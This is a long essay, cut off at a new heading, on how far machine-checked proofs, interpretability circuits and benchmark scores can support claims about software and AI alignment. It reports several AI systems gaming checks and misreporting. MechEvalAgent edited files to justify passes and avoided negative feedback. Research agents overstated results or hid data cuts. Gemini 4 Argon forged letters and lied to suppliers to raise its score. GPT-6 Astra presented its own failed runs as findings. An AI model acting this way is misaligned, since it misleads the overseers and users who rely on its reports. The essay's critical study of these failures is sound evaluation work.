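A specification is the exact formal statement of the property to be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post in which Buzzard set out his four questions, gives an example of a bad one, an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

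This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version and the failure would prompt someone to recheck the wording. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. One compiled "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis relied on placeholder definitions, which an author writes to get code to compile.

A file might define the zeta function with a placeholder, such as the constant 1. The statement "every zero has real part 1/2" is then true because the function has no zeros, and the proof takes a line or two. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem has nothing to do with the real zeta function or with prime numbers.

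People can also assume that the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. But a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would have been wrong about one time in eight.

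For some theorems, just reading the statement is a large job. When Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in October, the file containing the statement drew on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups in the classification that belong to no regular family. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

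A proof that every finite simple group appears on a certain list rules out mistakes in the list's definitions that leave out a simple group. If a faulty definition replaced a genuine sporadic group with some other group, the genuine one would be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the theorem can still be proved if a faulty definition lets in too much. In the extreme case, an entry that matched every group would make the theorem trivial.

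In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), which uses Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture as its main example, Mark Adams argued that a large formal proof needs a rigorous audit by someone independent of the project. The auditor confirms that the software derived the theorem without unwanted axioms, reads the final statement and its definitions, and checks that the way they are displayed isn't misleading.

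An audit like this is much less work than refereeing. For the classification, an auditor would read 5,600 lines instead of the whole proof. But the result is still a human judgment rather than a certificate because, as Pollack explained, only one side of the comparison is formal. Auditors can gain confidence in the definitions by using them to prove familiar facts, as Loeffler and Stoll did with the zeta function. Long use by many people also helps, which is why the Riemann statement, already in Mathlib, was much easier to trust than one a prover had written for the occasion. Max and Thomas suggest treating every new formal definition with the suspicion mathematicians have for a new axiom.

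### When the theorem is about a machine

A machine-checked theorem about prime numbers can be relied on if the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly. A theorem about software must also match the behavior of a physical computer, and the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can make that match certain.

1. A deductive proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises. It cannot make the conclusion more certain than they are.
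2. People use the word "program" for two things. One is a set of instructions for an abstract machine, which exists only as a definition. The other is something that causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way.
3. Premises about an abstract machine are true by definition. If the definition says that an instruction adds two numbers, it adds them. A proof about a program on such a machine can therefore be conclusive.
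4. Premises about a physical machine are empirical. Someone has to find out by observation whether this chip adds correctly, and the next observation may go the other way.
5. So no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program.

Fetzer concluded that verification, as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform, "is not even a theoretical possibility". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had also doubted program verification, because they thought nobody would read and discuss the proofs. Fetzer shared their doubt but not their reason, since even a proof that everyone had read and discussed would be about an abstract machine.

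The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them signed a letter that attacked the journal for publishing it and complained that Fetzer had distorted the field's aims. They had a point, since a researcher who says "assuming that the hardware works" has already granted the fourth premise. But Fetzer's premises are hard to deny, and the conclusion does follow if "guarantee" means certainty. By the same reasoning, an engineer's calculation cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, but the calculation is still useful. The argument does not address how often the empirical premises fail in practice, and several verified systems have since provided evidence on this.

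seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can reach. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that everything its roughly 8,700 lines of C code can do is allowed by an abstract specification. It follows, for example, that the code never writes past the end of a block of memory. During the work, they found well over a hundred defects in code that people had already tested and used.

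Klein and colleagues also listed what they had assumed to be correct: the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, and the boot code that sets up the kernel before the theorem begins to apply. This list is a practical version of Fetzer's fourth premise, and it gave other researchers specific assumptions to work on. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler for one processor family by proving that the compiled machine code matched the C code.

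Hardware remained on the list of assumptions, and in January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processors. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need it. They discard the results they don't need, but the work leaves traces in timing that an attacker can measure to learn secrets. The seL4 proofs did not describe this behavior, so the theorem remained true while some of the machines running seL4 leaked information. Nobody could have learned this from the proof, as Fetzer would have predicted. The developers had to add a defense against Meltdown.

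CompCert is a C compiler by Xavier Leroy with a proof, in Rocq, that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random valid C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and checked whether the compiled versions gave the same output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point.

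Researchers also found bugs in CompCert. Some were in the front end, which turns C into a simpler internal language and which the proof did not yet fully cover. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but CompCert could still produce an instruction that no real PowerPC can execute. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error.

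Yang and colleagues found no bugs, however, in the verified middle of the compiler, where all the other compilers they tested had optimization errors. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing (the work of one processor running for six years), they could no longer find a program with Csmith that the development version of CompCert compiled wrongly. This is stronger evidence because they had found hundreds of bugs in other compilers with the same tool.

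Human attackers are a harder test than a random program generator. In 2012 DARPA, the US defense research agency, began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that rebuilt the software of several vehicles and hired a red team of professional attackers to break into them. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards describe the results in *The HACMS program* (2017). The red team had taken over an ordinary quadcopter without much trouble, but it could not break into the rebuilt one, even with six weeks and the full source code.

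A later test used Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter running seL4. This time the red team started with full control of one compartment of the onboard computer and still could not reach the flight controls.

The proofs only partly explain this result. Much of the helicopter's software was old and unverified, and the engineers had isolated it in separate compartments. They also wrote new code in languages that rule out many common errors. The kernel proof mattered because the safety of the whole design depended on those compartments. A determined government could spend longer than six weeks on an attack, but these attackers had strong reasons to succeed and started from a better position than most real attackers would.

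Gopinathan ran a similar test on a Lean program in the spring of 2026, a few months before he took apart the Collatz proof. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Gopinathan describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which he wrote as kirancodes. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, then told it to find bugs. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program nearly 106 million times on inputs designed to break it.

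Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the code that reads the headers of archive files, which had no theorems. If the header of a 156-byte file gave an enormous size for its contents, the program would crash trying to allocate that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which allocated n + 24 bytes to store n bytes of data. A 64-bit counter returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes allocated only 23, and the program could then write far past the end of that space. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

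The clean result for the rest of the program is good evidence, but only part of it is evidence for the proofs, because Claude was looking mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language design prevents many of those without any theorem. The theorem about compressing and decompressing is also weaker than it sounds, since a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files made by other programs, which are the ones an attacker would send. Lean-zip has other theorems, but a user would have to read all of them to know what the proofs guarantee.

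Fetzer was right that none of these proofs could guarantee how a machine would behave. They persuaded people partly because they came with lists of their assumptions, and partly because testers who had broken other systems repeatedly failed to break the parts the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were in parts already marked as unproved, such as CompCert's front end and lean-zip's archive reader. The rest came from descriptions of the hardware or from software underneath the program, and in each case engineers could identify the failed assumption and fix the fault or defend against it.

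## Interpretability explanations and published circuits

Interpretability researchers often publish their explanation of a behavior as a circuit, the part of the network that they say produces it. Anyone who has the weights can test this claim by running the network, so in that respect it is easier to check than most evidence about AI systems. But the resulting score doesn't settle whether the explanation is correct, because it depends on how researchers run the test, and several incompatible explanations can all score well.

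### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

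The claim is about attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Wang and colleagues found that 26 do most of the work on this task, in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Others use this signal to steer the final heads' attention away from "John".
3. The final heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

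The researchers found these heads by working backward from the model's output. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced a single head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If "Mary" then lost much of its lead, that head was carrying information needed for the task.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its finished circuit by ablation, which means disabling parts of a network. It disabled every attention head outside the circuit by replacing the head's output with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as their grammar, but removes information about which name appeared twice.

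The researchers then compared the circuit with the full model. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next word, and the gap between two words' logits determines how much more likely one is than the other. The average gap between the right and wrong names was 3.56 in the full model. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". With only the circuit working normally, the average gap was 3.10, or 87% of the original. This 87% is the circuit's faithfulness score, a measure of how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

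### The measurement and the story

Anyone can repeat the measurement and check that 26 heads preserve 87% of the logit gap on sentences built from 15 templates, with the other heads averaged out in this particular way. The descriptions of some heads as "detecting duplicates" and others as "moving names" are interpretations that the measurement does not establish, and each needs its own evidence.

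This evidence is good for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues fed names directly through these heads' weights, the top five output words included the same name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had less evidence for the heads that detect duplicates, and wrote that they had skipped some checks for lack of time. They also did not explain the role of the MLPs, the network's other main components, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

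A high score doesn't show that the circuit is complete either. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads compensated. So they added a stricter test, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model have about the same effect. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit gaps of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, almost the whole original gap. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit gap, closer than the 26-head circuit, even though it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

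Backup heads like these could make an alignment claim false. Suppose a developer finds the circuit behind some unwanted behavior, deletes it, and announces that the model can no longer behave that way. If the model has such backups, the behavior could survive nearly intact, and the developer could not have predicted this from the circuit's faithfulness score.

### Scores that depend on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test of the indirect-object circuit with small changes. They replaced a head's output with its value on one other sentence instead of an average, or disabled individual connections instead of whole heads. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored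 the wrong name higher. The version that disables connections had a median score well over 100%, and it arguably tests the claim by Wang and colleagues most directly, because they defined their circuit as a set of connections.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit gaps are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

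Miller and colleagues list six such choices, which give a few hundred possible combinations, though not all of these combinations make sense. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination. A researcher who wanted a flattering score could try several combinations and report the best.

Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence under a single method. The circuit matched the model on average because very high and very low scores partly canceled out, but it did not match on many individual sentences. This variation matters more for safety than for linguistics because alignment claims are often about rare cases.

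Two valid methods can disagree about whether a connection belongs to a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network that others had compiled from a known program, so its workings were already known. At each point in a text, the network outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses one of its connections only to learn each character's position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing its signal with the one from another text changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems not to belong. Both results are correct, because the first method tests whether the network needs the signal at all and the second tests whether it needs anything in the signal that varies between texts. "87% faithful" therefore means little until a paper says exactly what it disabled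 and how.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits with signals from altered prompts, then with averages instead. With averages, two circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared a strict test, which leaves only the circuit's connections switched on, with a looser and more common test, which also keeps every other outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

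### Several explanations for one network

The explanation of a circuit is itself the claim, so a rival explanation that passes the same tests is a reason to doubt the first. Having several proofs of a theorem doesn't raise this doubt, because they all establish the same theorem.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a network small enough to allow it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 competing circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

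They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. Even a single unit can have two readings. Suppose it adds its two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if a researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Nothing in the network determines which cutoff is right, and the choice affects how one can read the later units.

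Interventions still left more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing a unit had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Every other small network they trained had more than one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one.

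These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say that large language models may behave differently. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, which is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks. But nobody can search a large model exhaustively, so anyone who claims that its circuit is unique has to argue for it.

Two circuits that look different may still be versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small open models, all for the task of copying a word from an earlier sequence, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but they worked on each other's words, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method also distinguished the mechanisms in six small networks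 that the researchers knew used two separate ones. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from the search procedure, which has to choose between interchangeable connections. The researchers suggest running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select, but they still warn against treating any single circuit as *the* mechanism.

### Explanations of noise

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false alarms.

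*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. Its main example uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. The researchers trained probes to tell whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative from the internal numbers of BERT, a Google language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. A researcher might ordinarily have concluded from this that BERT represents sentiment.

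The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 untrained copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better at any layer. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in good reviews. The probe's accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still represent it. Probes for parts of speech did do better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies.

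The comparison gives a skeptic an easy test. The skeptic runs the same method on B random networks, counts how many score at least as well as the real one, adds 1, and divides by B + 1 to get a p-value. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A skeptic could also test a deception detector this way, since an untrained network does not deceive.

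The paper rightly calls this test a low bar. It rules out explanations that would fit any network, but not a wrong explanation that fits the real network. Each of the 85 XOR circuits computes the function perfectly, so comparing them with random networks would not show which one to believe.

### Rerunning the research

Skeptics may also doubt that a paper's experiments were carried out as described. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks this. It reads an interpretability project's report, runs the code, has a fresh AI session repeat the experiments without seeing the report, and tests the findings on new inputs or models. It records its judgments as pass or fail on a checklist.

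They tested it on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20, half replicating known results and half investigating open questions, and people had written the other ten. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

Some of the failures were serious. One AI agent trying to replicate the indirect-object circuit found a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, and reported that this "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Another agent computed its main figure from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and got 0.66 instead of the 0.72 that the full data gives. A human-written project on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the analyses in its paper.

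But the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten results are wrong. MechEvalAgent judged each project three times, and an item passed only if all three runs passed it. The reproducibility checklist has up to 11 items, so a project could need 33 passing judgments. If each judgment had an independent 2% chance of being a false alarm, about half of flawless projects judged on all 11 items would fail. The checklist also counts small faults, such as duplicated code, and the AI agents later fixed many of the errors in their code. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote of the three runs instead, more items passed, though missing statistical tests and faulty code remained the most common failures.

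Human judges found 87 failures in the same projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the judges had not, though some of those 51 reflect different readings of the checklist. The judges also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's findings above 4.7 out of 5. However, all three judges helped write the paper, and only one examined each project, so it is unknown how often two humans would have agreed. Independent judges would make these results much more convincing.

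The system's agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45% when Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code or let it read only the report.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers restricted its access to the files, but found that it still tended to avoid giving negative feedback. Lean's kernel has had bugs, but it has no such bias toward approval.

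### Why agreement with a published circuit proves little

One could instead check an AI research agent by comparing its explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this on six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments to work out what each component did. A second AI model then compared its answers with the published ones, and the agent seemed to do well.

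Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the heads by number and gave the published role of each. During the earlier experiments, it had not mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations had not used the paper's vocabulary. To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers gave it increasingly scrambled experimental results. Its accuracy barely changed until noise made up more than 70% of the results, then fell sharply. So Claude was using the evidence, but the researchers could not tell how much memory had helped it at lower levels of noise.

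The published answers can also be wrong. One paper labeled a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent graded against this label would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this test to score how well a set of groups puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Groups from published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups are clearly better than chance, though some scored only slightly above the neutral value of 0. The check requires only the weights and a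 few dozen example sentences, but it doesn't test whether a name like "name mover" correctly describes the heads in a group.

### Publishing the circuit

Outsiders found most of these problems because researchers had published their models and code. GPT-2 small's weights and Wang and colleagues' code are public, so Miller and colleagues could rerun the experiment without asking permission. One of the five questions to ask of any artifact is whether an outsider can run the check, and open weights and code make that possible. They also make cheating riskier, because others can try the choices that the author left out. They don't make the claim more exact or show that it follows from the score.

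Anthropic's circuit tracer, released as open-source software in 2025, makes this kind of checking easier. It approximates a model's computation with more readable units called features and draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. The website Neuronpedia hosts these graphs for several open models. A reader can strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as expected from the graph, and can test prompts that the author did not choose. Even if the output changes as expected, the explanation may not follow, because each graph covers one prompt and describes an approximation of the model. Outsiders cannot use the tool on Claude because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

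Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, requires the researcher to state exactly which information each part of the network uses. The test then replaces every signal with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a head only detects whether a name is repeated, its signal from any other sentence with a repeated name in the same place should work equally well. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left something out. A pass supports the explanation as well as the list of components, so it comes closer than an ordinary faithfulness score to showing that the claim follows.

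The method's drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Miller and colleagues explain that it treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through or skip each of 24 blocks, which makes almost 17 million paths even without counting the heads within a block separately. Miller and colleagues describe this kind of test as often intractable in practice and left it out of their own experiments.

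Benchmarks give different checkers the same test so that they reach the same verdict. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a public benchmark with four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used MIB, in which entrants submit circuits of several sizes and are scored on faithfulness across all of them. This prevents entrants from picking the one size or ablation that looks best.

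Sparse autoencoders are a popular method for breaking a network's internal numbers into supposedly more meaningful features. On the MIB benchmark, they did no better than the raw numbers at locating the variables a task depends on. In the competition, the entries that did particularly well at finding circuits combined several methods or removed components whose contribution was unstable, which fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' advice to trust only what keeps turning up. But MIB ranks methods for finding circuits, so a method that ranks first can still produce a wrong explanation of a model outside the benchmark. The scores also depend on the ablation the organizers chose.

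In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same behavior and a third found both partly right. To change how the field reviews its work, they propose a public platform where anyone can post replications, failed replications and criticisms of a paper at any time. Experts would turn the most useful checks into guidelines, and software would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

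That tracking would help a reader see what a paper claims and whether the evidence supports those claims, and a public record of failures would make selective reporting harder. It might also help reviewers agree, if they follow the same guidelines. The platform is only a proposal, though, and it depends on people volunteering to check each other's work. Lan and colleagues do not want the guidelines to become a checklist that makes a paper look rigorous, and they say that nobody should trust such a system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Lean's community similarly spent years trying to break its own tools, but it was testing programs with a precise definition of failure.

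### What partial explanations are good for

Defenders of this research can reply that an explanation need not be complete or unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example themselves and accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similarly practical view, but adds that even a useful explanation needs a comparison with random networks and an estimate of its uncertainty.

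The indirect-object circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Still, anyone can check the result by running the sentences through the model, without accepting the paper's claims about attention heads.

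Investigators can avoid most of the skeptics' objections to interpretability by treating an explanation as a lead. If the explanation suggests that a model will lie in some situation, and the model does lie there, the transcript is the evidence, and it no longer matters whether the explanation was unique or scored 87%. Researchers can measure how useful such leads are by planting a behavior in a model and seeing whether investigators find it, as the benchmark AuditBench does.

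The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small leaves 13% of the logit difference unexplained on the one kind of sentence it covers. That hardly matters for predicting which sentences will confuse GPT-2, but a similar omission would matter a great deal for showing that a model has no hidden goal, because the goal could be in the unexplained part.

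## Benchmark scores

A skeptic can check a benchmark score without understanding the network. If the questions and the model's weights are public, few results in AI are easier to reproduce. An outsider can download both and run the same scoring code, and should get nearly the same number.

An alignment claim covers far more than a benchmark score. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The score is no evidence of honesty, because a model could solve every task and still lie about how it did so. Some benchmark makers state the limits of their scores. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) presents 2,700 expert-level questions and warns that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research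 on its own.

Developers also test honesty and other alignment properties directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, did as well as or better than the company's recent models on most alignment measures. Such scores are relevant to alignment, but even a perfect one leaves room for many failures.

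### What a perfect score allows

If testers pick 10,000 situations independently and at random from those a model will encounter in use, and the model behaves honestly in all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of behaving honestly in all 10,000 situations, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives 10,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/10,000.

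After n clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Testers would need 3 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure a day, and more than a billion to bring it down to one a year.

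The trials also have to be independent. Testers often write a limited number of scenarios and vary the details. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 100 variations each, and the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the testers have only 100 independent trials. The limit then rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Even a correct limit on failures applies only to situations chosen the way the test situations were. Suppose the testers left out long tasks, which make up 1% of real use, and the model fails at a tenth of them. It would then fail at 1,000 long tasks a day, more than three times the supposed maximum, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal these failures.

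### What the questions measure

A model may have seen the test questions in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's exposure to old software vulnerabilities may have affected its results on cybersecurity benchmarks, so it built a new test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have memorized. This is good evidence of hacking skill. Honesty tests are harder to refresh this way because temptations to lie have no date of discovery.

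The answer key can be wrong too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organization FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions. An expert would lose marks on many of those questions, and a model with a nearly perfect score on them would more likely have learned the answer key than the subject matter.

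Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found recurring problems in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored the abilities they were named after.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third. The startup Andon Labs found that it had forged confirmation letters, refused refunds for defective goods and lied to suppliers, according to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). In its written reasoning, Argon concluded in one case that it should ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its final score. The bank balance measured profit accurately, but a shop owner who used it to decide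 whether to trust the model with a shop would have been badly misled, because cheating helped the score.

"Honest" also describes a lasting trait, which one test can't establish. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) counts a behavior as a trait of a model only if it is stable when the model repeats a task (a reliability of at least 0.70), it is consistent across different tasks (a correlation of at least 0.30), and at least 10% of its variation comes from differences between models. Most of the features in the study had almost no variation between models, but they were features of how models work and write, so the results aren't direct evidence about honesty. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so a behavior could qualify as a trait and still be a poor guide to what the model does in a new kind of task.

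### Averages and ties

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of 544 elementary questions, such as naming the colors of certain letters in a photograph of a neon sign. The test measures whether models can answer these questions, and slight variations of them, every time. Google says most benchmarks instead measure the limits of what models can do in fields such as math, coding and science.

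A high score on a single try can hide inconsistency. Suppose one model always fails the same 3% of questions, and another has an independent 3% chance of error on every answer. Both average 97% on a single try. But the first model gets the other 97% of questions right every time, while the second has only about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of getting any given question right five times in a row. Likewise, a model that reports honestly on its work 97% of the time, with independent lapses, has a 46% chance of at least one dishonest report in its first 20.

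Allowing repeated attempts can also raise a score. GPT-6 Astra's score on SRE-Bench rose from 88.0% to 99.2% when it had up to four attempts at each task. The higher figure is the relevant one for misuse, because an attacker can try again, but anyone relying on the model to behave well needs to know how often it succeeds on all four attempts.

A single average can hide large differences between models as well. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. But when Epoch graded both by hand on tasks from its own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and neither met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

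These percentages are shares of the items on a grading sheet that Epoch would also apply to a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of what a missed item can involve. In an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Its report would have misled anyone who trusted it, whether or not Astra understood its mistake.

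In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Depending on the test, the two models tie, Fable leads, or Astra leads. These results are compatible because each test covers different work. They suggest that two models with the same average on a set of alignment tests could differ a good deal in how safe they are to use.

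Epoch's result is probably closest to what an employer wants to know, but it is also the hardest of the three to check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, all from one organization. An outsider can recompute a multiple-choice score in an afternoon, but repeating Epoch's grading requires judges who know the work, and they may disagree.

### Models that recognize a test

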